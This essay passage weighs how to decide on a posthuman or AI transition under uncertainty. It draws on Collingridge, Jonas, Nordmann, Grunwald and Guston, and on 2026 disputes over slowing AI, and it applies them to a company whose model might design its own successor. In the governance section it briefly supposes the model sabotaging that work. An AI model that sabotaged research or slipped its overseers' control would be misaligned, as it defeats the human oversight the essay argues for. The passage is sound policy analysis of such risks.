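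The most important difference is that much of what people fear from a transition does not depend on what a posthuman's life is like. People can object to being killed by posthumans without knowing what it is like to be one. Paul's argument therefore supports Roden on whether posthuman lives would be worth living, but it gives no reason to suspend judgement about human extinction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew would have individuals make choices by combining the values of their past, present and future selves, with suitable weights. A similar way to make the decision about posthumans fairer would be to count the preferences of the beings it would create. This could go badly wrong, because the people who design posthumans might also choose what those posthumans want. A company could build ten billion minds that were glad to exist, and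 they would outvote humanity. Roden raised a related difficulty in 2018, arguing that a state can't settle the question by ordinary politics because the decision may change who has the right to decide.

Someone who becomes posthuman to find out what it is like may not survive the change. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and who tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If becoming posthuman changed a person that much, the posthuman who learned what it was like might not be the person who had wanted to know.

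A natural compromise is to try a small version of the change first. Sebo and Paul consider a student who takes a summer internship to find out whether a career in finance would change her. The internship may not tell her much unless it is enough like the career to start changing her. They think groups, including whole societies, face similar choices. A group can be so cautious that it pursues only goals it can already imagine, or so adventurous that it pursues goals it can neither imagine nor endorse.

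The compromise can still be worthwhile, because an experiment's risks need not grow as fast as its usefulness. Engineers can test in a locked workshop whether a robot can repair itself, without giving it a factory. They would learn little about what millions of such robots would do, but something about whether the robots could manage without people.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Roden's case against precaution resembles a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents it as a conflict between the conditions for knowing about a technology's dangers and the conditions for controlling them. Early on, the design is still changing and few people use the technology, so nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well. By the time the harms are clear, people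 depend on it. A city could have restricted cars easily in 1900, but few people foresaw smog or traffic jams. By 1960 both were well known, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

Roden infers from a similar dilemma that we should go ahead and find out. Collingridge thought that people who can't foresee their mistakes should make decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake's costs are small and easy to remove. For example, a country that isn't sure how much electricity it will need can order ten small power stations and cancel the last five. If it orders one enormous station, it may not learn for ten years that the station wasn't needed.

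Suppose a company has a model that could probably design its own successor with little human help, and has to decide whether to let it. On Collingridge's advice, the company would hand over a small part of the work at a time, keep enough human researchers to take it back, and regularly check that they still could. This is sensible even for people who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. However, some decisions can't be corrected, such as publishing the model's parameters, because the company can't recall the copies. The company may also be wrong that it can take the work back, and find out only when it tries. And keeping human researchers in reserve takes money and time, which gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't do it.

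The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave stricter advice in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that when forecasts of a technology's effects disagree and the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the bad forecast. He argued that people may gamble with their own possessions but not with the existence of humanity, and that they can live without a great improvement but cannot recover from extinction. Under this rule, the company would have to keep humans in charge of its research if handing it over might lead to human extinction, even if it was much more likely to lead to a cure for cancer.

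Jonas's rule has the advantage that people can apply it without knowing exact probabilities. Jonas also wanted to protect the essence of humanity, an aim Roden would reject, but the rule against gambling with human existence doesn't depend on that aim.

The rule is much less helpful when every option has a terrible forecast. The company might say that without better AI, an engineered virus could kill everyone. Jonas allowed people to risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but not to bring about a supreme good. Almost anyone racing to build the machine can claim this exception by saying that a dictatorship will build it if they don't. Testing such claims requires comparing how likely the two disasters are, which again depends on the disputed forecasts.

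### Taking the future less literally

Other philosophers think people should spend less time on these scenarios. In "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics" (2007), Alfred Nordmann objected to arguments that begin with a remote possibility and end by treating it as a present problem. For example, a writer says that *if* people could one day connect their brains directly to machines, *then* we would face certain moral questions. A few sentences later, the writer drops the "if" and treats the questions as urgent. Nordmann thought such arguments waste scarce ethical concern on imaginary technologies when real ones need attention.

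Part of his complaint is arithmetically sound. If a scenario needs five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Anyone who discusses only the last step ignores the 83 per cent chance that at least one step fails. But a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe is very large, and people may need years to prepare for it.

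Nordmann's advice would have the company focus on how its model is already used, including whether anyone checks its code and who is responsible when the code fails. His criticism applies well to Roden's posthuman swarms but less well to AI that helps build AI, which companies were already using in 2026. The main weakness of his approach is that a technology can move from speculation to use faster than philosophers and governments can respond.

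Armin Grunwald, who for many years led the German parliament's office of technology assessment, treats speculative futures as evidence about the present, because people base them on what they know, want and fear now. The visions can therefore be useful even if they are inaccurate. For example, 1950s magazine pictures of the kitchen of the future often showed a housewife surrounded by marvellous machines. They were a poor guide to the year 2000, but they reveal a good deal about what people in the 1950s expected of women.

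On this approach, when a company announces that its model will soon design its own successor, the public should ask what the company assumes and what it gains if investors believe the announcement. Those are good questions, but the answers don't settle whether to let the model design its successor, because a prediction can be true even if the company has a financial interest in it.

David Guston of Arizona State University developed an approach called anticipatory governance, which prepares for several futures without predicting which will happen. It has three parts. Researchers and officials imagine a range of plausible futures, members of the public discuss them, and social scientists work alongside engineers in the laboratory so that the discussion can influence what the engineers make. A hospital similarly trains its staff and keeps spare beds and a generator because these will help whether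 the next emergency is a flood or a train crash.

Before letting the model design a successor, the company might imagine the model failing, succeeding slowly, succeeding very quickly, or sabotaging the work. It could then decide who would watch for each outcome and who would have the authority to stop the work. But different futures can require opposite preparations. The company should tell few people about a dangerous model if thieves might steal it, but has to tell many if the public should help decide whether to build it. Public discussion can also take longer than training the next model, and it doesn't by itself give anyone the power to refuse.

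### Slowing down without knowing the date

These questions became practical in 2026, when people disputed whether to slow AI. The dispute included a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Amodei wrote that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry", a claim about the present that is easier to check than a forecast. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

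These steps are worth taking even if nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. Evaluators who work inside a company may discover a mistake sooner than outsiders would, which is part of what Collingridge wanted. Agreements between companies and countries would make it easier to act on what evaluators find, because a company that stopped would be less likely to lose its place to a rival. But such agreements are hard to reach and enforce, and if they fail, evaluators may report a danger that nobody is willing to stop.

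Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Delaying individual models also requires no long-range forecast, since each company waits for evidence about each model. It relies on tests revealing the danger before the model causes harm, and on every company being willing to delay. President Trump opposed restraint more broadly and vowed that month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

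The case against slowing also rests on the cost of delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs six million lives. There are about 8.3 billion people alive, so the delay saves as many of them as it costs if it lowers the chance of human extinction by

6 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

If the risk by 2100 is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median estimate in 2022, the delay would have to remove nearly a fifth of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 3 per cent, the AI specialists' median estimate, removing about a fortieth of it would be enough. The threshold would be far lower if one also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction.

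Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and a delay might even increase it. The risk would probably fall if all companies slowed down and used the year to learn how to control their models, but if only the most careful companies slowed down, less careful ones could overtake them. Independent evaluators would be useful even to people who reject a general slowdown, because a company that intends to delay only its dangerous models has to find out which ones they are.
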